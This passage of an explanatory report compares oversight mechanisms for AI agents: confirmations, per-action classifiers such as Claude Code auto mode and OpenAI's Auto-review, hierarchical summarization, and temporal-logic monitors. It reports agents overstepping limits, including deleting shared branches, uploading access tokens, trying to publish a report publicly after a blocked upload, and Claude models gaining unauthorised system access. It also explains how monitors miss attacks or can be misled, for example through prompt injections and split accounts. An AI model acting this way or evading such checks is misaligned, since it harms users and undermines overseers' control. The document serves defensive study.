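| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

For the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions. This is good evidence for confirmations, and better than the 90% figure for Operator, because OpenAI compared the same models on the same kind of task. The policy was much less effective against unauthorised messages, perhaps because recognising a purchase is easier than judging which messages need approval.

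GPT-6 Astra gained less from the policy because it made fewer mistakes without it. Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it, so the choice of model mattered more than the instruction to ask. But even with the policy, Astra carried out an unauthorised transaction in 4.3% of cases, which shows that a current model can still sometimes spend money without approval when a rule requires it. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so ordinary users shouldn't expect the same rate.

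### Tasks with several consequential actions

An agent with a 92% chance of asking before each consequential action is less likely to ask every time when a task needs several confirmations. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a birthday dinner. It has to book a table, send three invitations and order a cake, which makes five consequential actions. If the agent asks before each one with probability *a*, and the misses are independent, it asks all *n* times with probability *a*ⁿ. For this task that is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. In about a third of such tasks, at least one action goes ahead without approval.

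If the agent asks 94% of the time, the chance that the user gets all five questions rises only to 73%. The agent would have to ask roughly 99% of the time to raise that chance to 95%.

The confirmations are probably not fully independent. The three invitations go through the same email site, so an agent that fails to ask about the first may well fail to ask about the other two. This clustering raises the chance that a task gets all its confirmations to somewhere between 66% and 92%, but the tasks that go wrong contain more unapproved actions. The average stays at 0.4 missed confirmations per task.

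A missed confirmation does harm only if the action was wrong. If 5% of actions were wrong and the agent failed to ask about 8% of all actions, 0.4% would be both wrong and unapproved, assuming the two failures were independent. The share would be higher if the same misunderstanding caused both, which can happen. For example, an agent that mistakes a "Place order" button for a link to the next page will order too early and without asking, because it treats the click as ordinary navigation.

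### What a request has to show

When an agent asks for approval, the user can only catch mistakes that are visible in the request. OpenAI advises users to carefully check both the action and the information it would reveal before they approve it. To allow this check, the request needs to show the target (which site, account or person), the content, the amount, and what led the agent to propose the action.

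In the refund task, "Submit the refund form?" gives the user almost no information. A better request would be: "Ask the shop to refund $60 for the blue jacket, order 4471? The order number comes from the confirmation email of March 3." A user who wanted to return the green jacket could then see that the agent had chosen the wrong one.

Each of the five serious errors in the Operator test involved a specific detail: a recipient, a date, a food item, or which emails would lose their labels. A request for approval can easily omit such details. When Operator asked about deleting the GitHub notifications, it named the label but didn't say how many emails it would delete or whether the user could get them back.

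When the agent writes the approval request itself, the request depends on the agent's own understanding of its action, which may be wrong. Suppose the user wants a medication reminder for June 5. If the agent has misread this as July 5, the request will probably contain the wrong date, and the user can correct it. But if the agent has the right date and clicks the wrong day in the calendar, the request may still give the date as June 5, and the user would then approve a reminder for the wrong day. To avoid this, the harness can copy the details from the form into the request, or the user can check the page before answering.

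An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Operator to check their email, and the inbox contains a prompt injection. Operator asks the user before acting on it, which OpenAI presents as a success. But Operator's question begins, "There's an email from you with a link to a survey", and then falsely describes the survey as something the user had asked it to complete. Because the agent repeated the attacker's story as the reason for the action, a user in a hurry might well agree. Showing the sender's actual address would have been more useful.

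## The case for an automated check on each action

Confirmations fail when the agent doesn't ask for one or the user doesn't read the request. An automated check avoids both problems by having a second model examine each proposed action before the harness runs it, whether or not the agent treated the action as important. The second model is fast enough to check every action.

An automated check on each action matters most when harm, such as a leak through a web address, doesn't involve a recognisable final step. A user who had to approve every address would soon stop reading them. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, chose not to ask users for permission site by site because, in its experience, repeated prompts with little context train people to ignore warnings. A model can check the hundredth address as closely as the first.

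A separate checker also has a narrower job than the agent, since it only has to decide whether an action should run. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the checker that OpenAI built for Codex, its coding agent. They argue that optimising an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat a request for approval as another obstacle. OpenAI can test and improve the checker's decisions separately from the agent.

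On this view, people should handle only the cases that the checker can't settle. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. It took 9,280 in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it could work without approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The checker approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Cutting 720 questions to three saves a lot of time, but these numbers don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

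### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google announced its User Alignment Critic in December 2025. Parker describes how it works with the planner, the model that reads web pages and chooses actions:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to the cart.
2. The critic receives metadata about the action and judges whether it serves the user's stated goal.
3. If the critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. If it vetoes the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which makes a new plan.
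4. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that its task is simpler because it only approves or rejects each action. This argument is convincing when an action has nothing to do with the request, such as forwarding a bank statement when the request is about a refund.

The argument is less convincing when the reason for an action appears only on the page. Suppose the shop handles refunds through a separate returns company with its own website. The user never mentioned that company, and the critic can't read the page that links to it. Chrome runs a variant of the critic before the agent opens a new site, so the critic would have to either block a legitimate step or approve an address it can't connect to the request.

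Parker doesn't specify what the metadata includes or give detection or false alarm rates, so the case for the critic rests on its design.

Brave uses a similar "alignment checker" in the AI browsing feature it has opened to early testers. The checker receives Brave's instructions, the user's prompt and the agent's response, but no raw page content. When it flags an action, Brave warns the user and requires explicit permission, whereas Chrome first has the planner try again. Brave acknowledges that a hostile page can influence the agent's response, which can then carry an attack to the checker. Chrome's critic may be vulnerable in the same way if its metadata includes text that the planner wrote, such as the body of an email.

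### Auto mode: what the classifier sees

Anthropic has published much more about auto mode, which it released in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company drew on an internal log of incidents. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In both cases, the agent was not under attack but was trying to help and went further than the user wanted. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour.

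The agent can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files in the project folder without one, because version control lets the user review the changes. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

For each action it checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the operations the agent has requested. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a claim like "the user implicitly approved this earlier" might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of the tool calls, such as files and web pages, because these may contain prompt injections.

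Anthropic gives the example of a file containing an instruction to send a list of passwords to a web address for "validation". The classifier's input excludes the file but includes the agent's attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which the user didn't ask for.

The classifier follows a written template with more than twenty rules about what to block. It has to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script. It must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

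One incident in Anthropic's log resembles the problem of the two jackets. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant a different job. The classifier only has to detect that the agent guessed, not identify which job the user meant.

This partly answers the argument that only the user knows which jacket didn't fit. But in the refund task, the user told the agent to find the order number in the mailbox, so a form containing an order number looks authorised. A classifier can't tell whether the agent found one order or two unless it can see the search results.

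Users can add their own limits in conversation. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the limit. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. A fixed rule in the settings avoids this problem.

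### A quick filter and a second look

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only occasionally.

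Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions by its coding agent:

| Measure | Test set | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed, and it adds a miss whenever it wrongly clears a flag. On these figures, it cleared about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overreaching actions that the filter had caught.

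Adding the second stage greatly reduces false alarms. If the same rates applied to a 30-action browser task, and false alarms were independent, the filter alone would block at least one harmless action in 93% of tasks. With both stages, that would fall to 11%. But the second stage also raises the miss rate on real overreach from about one in 15 to one in six.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so the classifier might catch anywhere from seven to nine in ten such actions. Anthropic's set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the classifier might do worse on overreach that nobody noticed. The result for data leaks is more precise because there were 1,000 cases, but Anthropic generated them for the test. The harmless actions came from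 the company's own employees, whose work may not resemble a typical customer's.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reads every request. Few people may be that careful, since auto mode caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did in a later Anthropic study. Even so, the company advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with auto mode.

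### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Most false alarms therefore lead to one extra attempt instead of an interruption. This is partly why Anthropic can tolerate a 0.4% false alarm rate in tasks with hundreds of actions.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes prompting the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for a retry. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

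The fallback works only if a person is present. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run if the run reached either limit. Anthropic's current documentation describes a looser rule, under which the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

Each time the agent tries again, the classifier has another chance to make a mistake. If a dangerous action had a 17% chance of getting through on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, at least one of three attempts would get through about 43% of the time. The real chance is probably lower, since the classifier is likely to judge similar actions the same way and the agent often changes its plan. But the calculation shows why a limit on repeated blocks is necessary.

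The new plan can also be worse than the old one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. A failed upload prompted this attempt, but a block puts an agent in much the same position. If a checker blocked our refund agent from using the returns company's website, the agent might try to email the shop in the user's name.

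### Automatic approval in the browser

In August 2026, Anthropic brought this mechanism to its browser agent. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that reviews actions such as opening a new website or typing text into a page, and blocks those that don't match the user's original request. "Automatically approve" is now the default mode in the version of the side panel that runs on Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work.

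After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking for permission at each step, though Anthropic's permissions guide doesn't specify how many blocks this takes. In every mode, some decisions stay with the user, such as granting an authorisation or changing permission settings. For work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, the guide recommends closely reviewing what Claude does or switching back to manual approval. This advice is a substantial concession to the case for human approval, because mistakes in those tasks do the most harm.

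Another difference from auto mode is that the browser version's automated check, according to Anthropic's safety guide, has access to the latest screenshot. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the effect of a coding command is usually clear from its text, while the effect of a click often depends on what is on the page. A command to delete a folder names the folder, but a click at a certain point on the screen might land on "Cancel" or "Send", and the check couldn't tell which without the screenshot.

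The screenshot could also help the checker notice that a refund form shows $600 when the user mentioned $60. But it doesn't include the email that the agent read three steps earlier, so the checker still can't verify the order number. It also exposes the checker to any text an attacker has put on the page, which auto mode's original design was meant to prevent. The screenshot creates a privacy risk too, because Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. If the agent is working in the user's mailbox, that copy may contain parts of private emails.

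Even with a screenshot, the checker has to understand what a button does, and the models that Zheng and colleagues tested often didn't. A checker built on a model similar to the agent's may also misread the same pages, and would then fail when the agent does.

Anthropic's announcement reports that almost no prompt injection attacks succeeded with these checks in place, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate for ordinary browsing or a miss rate for overreach. The 0.4% and 17% figures come from coding, where the classifier processes different material and version control can undo many mistakes, so they are only a rough guide to how the browser version performs.

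Checking each action also takes time and computing power. In Claude Code, a separate classifier request adds a round trip before the action runs. In Chrome, automatic approval uses more of the customer's allowance than the other modes.

Anthropic has nevertheless made automatic approval the default more widely. On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week. Before the August change, the company had tested auto mode internally and with outside security testers, and it used the findings to strengthen the check across its products. But it notes that the published data is specifically about Claude Code, so people who use the other apps for email or office work are relying on a check whose published results come mainly from programming.

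### OpenAI's Auto-review

Auto-review, OpenAI's checker for Codex, examines fewer actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the checker runs only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, for example to run a command outside the sandbox. In the browser, the boundary is a new website or domain. Once Auto-review has approved a site, it doesn't review each click there.

In the refund task, Auto-review would judge whether the agent may open the webmail site and the shop, but not whether it should submit the form. The user has to rely on the agent to ask for confirmation before submitting it.

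ChatGPT's cloud browser also divides decisions between automated checks and the user. MacStories describes an "Auto approve" setting in which ChatGPT checks each new site for relevance and risk instead of asking the user. According to Notebookcheck, approving a site doesn't approve what the agent does there, so the user still confirms bookings and payments. OpenAI has thus automated decisions about which sites the agent may visit but still has users confirm the most consequential actions, while Anthropic has automated many decisions about the actions themselves.

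OpenAI is also more cautious about defaults. Its Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, recommends manual approval for most tasks, and desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved by hand. The remaining 0.9% is roughly a false alarm rate, though staff may have wrongly approved some of those requests. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. This is higher than auto mode's 83% on real cases, but auto mode also did better on synthetic tests, catching 94.3% of data leaks.

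Trębacz and colleagues also found cases in which testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They don't expect this kind of check to ever give firm guarantees, and they warn that it isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

Auto-review's limits on repeated refusals resemble auto mode's. Auto-review stops the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Any approval resets the count of consecutive refusals, so without the second limit an agent could continue indefinitely by mixing harmless requests with bad ones. A user can override a refusal, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and Auto-review still checks the retry and may refuse it again.

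### How much the checker should see

These checkers differ most in how much they see of what the agent wrote and read:

| Checker | What triggers a check | Agent's explanations | Content the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic | Each proposed action | Not specified | No raw page content |
| Brave's checker | The agent's response | Visible | No raw page content |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | Actions not already allowed or blocked by a rule | Hidden | Hidden |
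| Claude in Chrome | Each action in automatic mode | Not specified | Latest screenshot |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Requests to cross a boundary | Visible, except hidden reasoning | Relevant tool outputs |

Auto mode's classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls, the classifier had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

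OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice. Auto-review sees relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. That should help it tell a sensible action from a strange one, but it can also let an attacker's text reach the reviewer. The two companies used different test cases, so comparing their figures doesn't show which choice is better.

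The main drawback of hiding content from a checker is that it can't trace where a detail came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent acts on "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for better protection against prompt injection.

Ordinary software can give the classifier some of the missing information without showing it everything. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether the repository that the agent wants to send code to is public or private. The agent doesn't write these reports, so it can't slant them.

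Anthropic added much of this context after a two-week trial with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate for normal use.

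A browser could supply facts in the same way. In the refund task, the harness could copy the order number and amount from the form and report that the mailbox search returned two confirmations from the same shop. The checker still couldn't determine which jacket was too small, but the two confirmations would show that the agent had picked one of two orders, which is a good reason to ask the user.

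## The case for judging the whole task sequence

A user who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the button, or may be running a click farm, which collects advertising money through fake clicks. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* to explain why Anthropic needed a new way to look for abuse when it released computer use in October 2024. The click is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how often the user asks for it, on which pages, and who gets paid.

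On this view, some harms arise only from a combination of steps, so checking each action separately can't detect them. If the same action occurs in both a harmless sequence and a harmful one, a check that sees only that action has to return the same verdict both times, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. A more capable model wouldn't help, because its input would still lack the rest of the sequence.

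*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying programming-language methods to agents, gives several examples of failures that involve more than one action. An agent can make purchases that are each acceptable but together exceed the user's budget. It can schedule meetings that are each valid but overlap. It can also pass private information through a series of steps to someone who shouldn't have it.

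Sometimes the missing context is the purpose of the task. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that copied a user's pictures into a folder called "upload". A monitor that received only the commands classified them as harmless, as they would be in a backup. When the monitor also received the instruction and the agent's reasoning, it flagged the task, because the instruction was to secretly prepare the pictures for theft.

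The checkers in the previous section already use some history. Auto mode's classifier, for example, receives the agent's earlier tool calls and could detect a third purchase in a row. But it is used to decide whether the next action should run. People who favour judging the sequence want a monitor designed to track totals, the order of events and the origin of data, and to judge the steps together.

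### Hierarchical summarization

Anthropic's usual classifiers gave each interaction a score, and the company looked for accounts with many bad scores. This fails for a click farm. If the classifier rates every click as harmless, a thousand clicks still give the account a violation rate of zero. Sumers and colleagues (all at Anthropic) therefore added a method called hierarchical summarization, which they published in February 2025. It works like this:

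1. A model summarises each interaction, meaning everything the agent's model received and what it wrote in reply. The original may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and include screenshots. The summary takes a few hundred tokens and records the user's intent and any real-world outcome.
2. A model then summarises hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on how that user employs the agent and what harm might result.
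3. The model assigns the use to a harm tier, following written definitions and examples. The tier determines which reports go to a person.
4. The report cites representative interactions as evidence.
5. A human reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

Summarizing each interaction makes it possible for the model to compare them. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the full record is 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. At 300 tokens per summary, the same history takes up 90,000 tokens. For a click farm, each summary might record only that the agent clicked a banner advertisement, but 300 such summaries in a row are hard to explain as interface testing.

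The citations let the reviewer verify the report's claims. The random cases help guard against a report that rests on a few unrepresentative interactions.

The model is also instructed to flag clearly harmful use that the definitions don't cover. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which weren't listed in the definitions.

To validate the method, members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of interactions from real use and staged attacks with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful.

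These figures cover only the first step. At a 4% error rate, a report built from 300 summaries would include about 12 unreliable ones. Those errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, which appears in nearly all the summaries, but a single serious act may appear in just one. Sumers and colleagues found the user-level reports highly reliable in practice and used reviewers' decisions to measure and improve the harm tiers, but they published no detection or false alarm rate for the reports or the tiers.

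Aside from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they found in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They also saw Claude regularly refuse prohibited requests. This is mildly reassuring about the first few months of computer use, but without a detection rate it's hard to know how much abuse the monitoring system missed.

### What the summaries miss

Because the review happens afterwards, it can shut down a click farm but can't prevent the first clicks. It also looks for abuse by the account's owner, so it does little to protect a user whose agent makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction.

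A summary of a few hundred tokens also has to leave out almost everything. It may record that the agent submitted a refund form but omit the order number, which is the detail most likely to be wrong. The reports usually cover one user, so a click farm could spread its work over many accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic's separate system, Clio, looks for patterns across users.

A false alarm at this level can get someone's account banned, whereas a false alarm during a task usually adds one extra prompt. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those totals cover every kind of enforcement, so they don't show how often summarization leads to a wrongful ban.

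Privacy is a larger problem for browser agents than for most software, because an agent that works in a mailbox passes private emails through the model. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the originals, and only its Safeguards team uses the system. Summaries arguably reduce intrusion, since reviewers can read a few relevant cases instead of ordinary traffic.

Large customers wanted stronger protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes months of talks with eight members of a financial-industry group about who holds the data, what automated review can access and when a person may look at it. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in September 2026, the records used to detect misuse can stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Nothing suggests that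 ordinary users of browser agents get the same choice.

### Later versions

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company extended hierarchical summarization from computer use to potentially harmful cyber activity. Anthropic uses the technique to look for harms that are visible only across an account's activity, such as automated influence operations.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes a related system for its employees' coding agents. A supervising model reviews at least 10% of the agents' code edits and commands, each together with the actions that came before it. It flags about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removes common false alarms, a tool summarizes the rest, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

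That is one full transcript for every 500 flags, so the system depends heavily on the filter and the summaries. In the largest test in Anthropic's evaluation, the supervising model caught 91% of the synthetic attacks, but the evaluation did not test the filter.

Sampling also covers early actions better than late ones, and in a browser task the consequential action often comes near the end. Suppose the supervisor runs on a random 10% of actions in a 30-action task, and each time reviews everything the agent has done so far. It can see a dangerous tenth action when it happens or at any of the 20 later actions, so the probability that it sees the action is 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%. For a dangerous final action, the probability is only 10%.

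Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows what can happen when review comes too late. In July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then built a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Although these tests were not browser tasks, a browser agent can also do damage that a later review can't undo.

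### Monitors that remember

To stop a harmful combination of actions, a monitor must keep a record of the earlier steps and use it before the next action runs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes this basic cycle.

1. **Intercept:** the monitor holds a proposed action *t* while the task is in state *s*.
2. **Project:** it calculates the state that the action would produce, *s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*), without running the action.
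3. **Test:** it applies a rule Π to the projected state, which gives either Allow or Block.
4. **Allow or block:** if the rule allows the action, the action runs and *s*′ becomes the current state. Otherwise the monitor discards *s*′, keeps *s* and sends the agent an explanation.

The state is a short set of facts that the rules need, such as how much the agent has spent or whether the user has confirmed an order. Barke and Murali also propose that the monitor store where each fact came from and when, because facts can go out of date. If a calendar agent checked someone's availability early in a long conversation, the monitor should require a new check before the agent books the meeting.

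Suppose a user asks a browser agent to book a three-part train journey for no more than $100. The browser limits each purchase to $50, and each of the three tickets costs $40.

| Ticket | Limit of $50 per purchase | Total if the purchase goes ahead | Budget of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow | $40 | Allow |
| 2 | Allow | $80 | Allow |
| 3 | Allow | $120 | Block |

The limit on single purchases allows all three tickets, so the user pays $120. A monitor that keeps a running total blocks the third ticket. It then has to return the total to $80, because if it kept the projected $120, it would block even a later $10 bus ticket.

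A lower limit per purchase wouldn't solve the problem. A limit of $33 would keep three purchases under $100 but not four, and it would block a single $60 ticket that the user can afford.

### Writing a rule over a sequence

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that checks rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). The table uses a simplified version of the paper's notation, in which ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then". The budget rule comes from the train example, and the others follow examples in the paper.

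| Rule in words | Formula | What the monitor remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending never exceeds $100 | G(spent ≤ 100) | The running total |
| The agent makes at most two transfers | G(transfers ≤ 2) | The number of transfers |
| The agent gives no refund before a policy check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund | Whether the check has happened |
| After a money-laundering check, nobody changes the file | G(check → G ¬change) | Whether the check has happened |
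| A confirmation follows every refund | G(refund → F confirmation) | Whether a confirmation is still due |

The rule about the policy check has two parts. The first forbids any refund until the check has happened. On its own, it would also require the check to happen eventually, so an agent that skipped the check would break the rule even if it issued no refund. The second part prevents this by allowing tasks with no refund.

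A program can turn this rule into a two-state machine. It starts in the "unchecked" state, where it blocks any refund. After a policy check, it moves to "checked" and allows refunds from then on. It doesn't have to reprocess earlier actions, so the hundredth action takes no longer to check than the second.

The agent can't break the confirmation rule while the task is still running, because it could always send the confirmation later. ContrAgent therefore can't enforce the rule by blocking an action. It reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation.

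Barke and Murali illustrate an ordering rule with an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The agent looks up order 4821, whose return status is "not shipped", and checks the return policy. At step 3, it tries to refund $127. The amount and order number are correctly formatted, but the monitor blocks the call because the shop hasn't received the item. The agent then makes a new plan and asks for confirmation of the return.

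After blocking an action, ContrAgent can redirect the agent to a safer one or pass the decision to a person. Barke and Murali recommend replanning while a mistake is still recoverable, but stopping or calling in a person once the agent has sent an email or submitted an order.

### Where text from the mailbox may go

In our refund task, the most serious danger was that a malicious email could make the agent send a bank statement to an attacker. A sequence rule can address this without having to recognise the malicious email:

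G(mailbox read → G ¬send elsewhere)

Once the agent has read the mailbox, it may send data only to the shop for the rest of the task. The monitor records the mailbox read at step 2, then allows the agent to open the shop's website at step 4 and submit the form at step 6. If the agent tries to forward the statement, the monitor blocks it. The monitor also blocks any attempt to open the attacker's website, because a web address can carry data.

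This rule is simple but blunt. If the shop uses a separate returns company, the monitor will block that company's website until someone adds it to the rule.

A more precise rule tracks where sensitive data goes instead of blocking every other channel through which it could leave. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe such a rule for files. A copy of a sensitive file is sensitive, and a file that combines two others is sensitive if either of them is. If a tool removes private details from a file, the result is sensitive only if the original was and the tool failed. When the agent tries to send a file out, the monitor checks whether it is labeled sensitive.

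In the refund example, everything the agent reads in the mailbox would get a label. The rule would let the order number go into the shop's form and keep all other labelled text inside the mailbox. The agent could then visit the returns company's website, as long as the web address contained nothing from an email.

ContrAgent checks where a value came from by matching text, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't track information the language model has reworded. For example, an agent could describe the balance on a bank statement in its own words, and no string would match. To be safe, the monitor could label everything the model writes after it opens the mailbox, but that would bring back the blunt rule.

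Labels can also be uncertain. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe two messages that may refer to a confidential client, with probabilities of 45% and 25%. A monitor that blocks anything above 50% would clear each message separately. But if the agent sends out text based on both, the chance that at least one mentions the client is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't. Their monitor carries the probabilities forward and calculates the worst case, so it can block text based on several messages that would each pass alone.

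None of these rules would detect that the agent chose the wrong jacket, because the order numbers for the green and blue jackets come from the same mailbox and go to the same form.

Every such rule is harder to apply to a browser agent. The shop's agent makes a call named "issue refund", with the order and amount as separate values. A browser agent clicks at a point on the screen, and other software has to work out that the click sends an email or spends $40. If that software relies on a model, the model's errors can cause the rule to be misapplied. The monitor could use network traffic instead, but it would still have to interpret that traffic for each website.

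### Fixed rules or a model as the judge

A fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same record, and text on a web page can't override it. It is also fast. In one test by Xiao and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Sponsio Labs, ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with roughly 50 to 500 milliseconds for model-based checks.

A rule covers only what its author thought of. Barke and Murali imagine a rule governing when an agent may reply to an email it has read. An agent that reads the email, leaks a password and then replies satisfies the rule, because the rule doesn't cover passwords. They suggest a stricter monitor that by default forbids every action no rule explicitly allows. That works for an agent with one narrow job, but it would be hard to list in advance everything a general browser agent may do.

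A language model can instead read the record so far and judge whether it makes sense. *Back to Basics* (2026) includes instructions for such a judge. Given the task and everything the agent did, the judge looks for anything the user would find concerning and considers whether the agent's judgment calls were justifiable. It must support its assessment with at least ten quotations from the record, which should make invented reasons easier to spot.

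This approach suits open-ended requests. No one is likely to write a rule for "deal with my inbox", but a model might notice that an agent has replied to 12 clients and then, for no apparent reason, changed the password recovery address. However, the model's verdicts can vary between runs, and reading the complete record exposes the model to whatever an attacker wrote in the emails.

On a long task, the record can also exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). If each of 50 actions adds 2,000 tokens, a judge that rereads the whole record before each action would process 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.55 million tokens. Reading the final 100,000-token record once would take about 4% as many tokens, but it would come too late to block anything. Summarizing the earlier steps would reduce the number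 of tokens but could omit the detail that matters. Even so, Tian and colleagues found that hierarchical summarization improved detection in their test.

The two methods can also work together. ContrAgent uses a language model to turn ordinary instructions or a policy document into formulas, then translates the formulas back into plain language so a person can check them. A browser agent's user could write "don't spend more than $100," and a model would turn that into a fixed rule once, before the task starts, so no model would have to judge each purchase.

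Another option is a monitor that learns what normal sequences look like. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes one that builds a profile from past tool calls and flags new sequences that don't fit it. The monitor has to allow for harmless variation, since an agent guiding a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress may contact orthopaedics before psychiatry or the other way round. This method is probably better suited to a hospital or shop that runs the same process every day than to a personal browser agent, whose tasks may have little in common.

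### Reviewing the plan first

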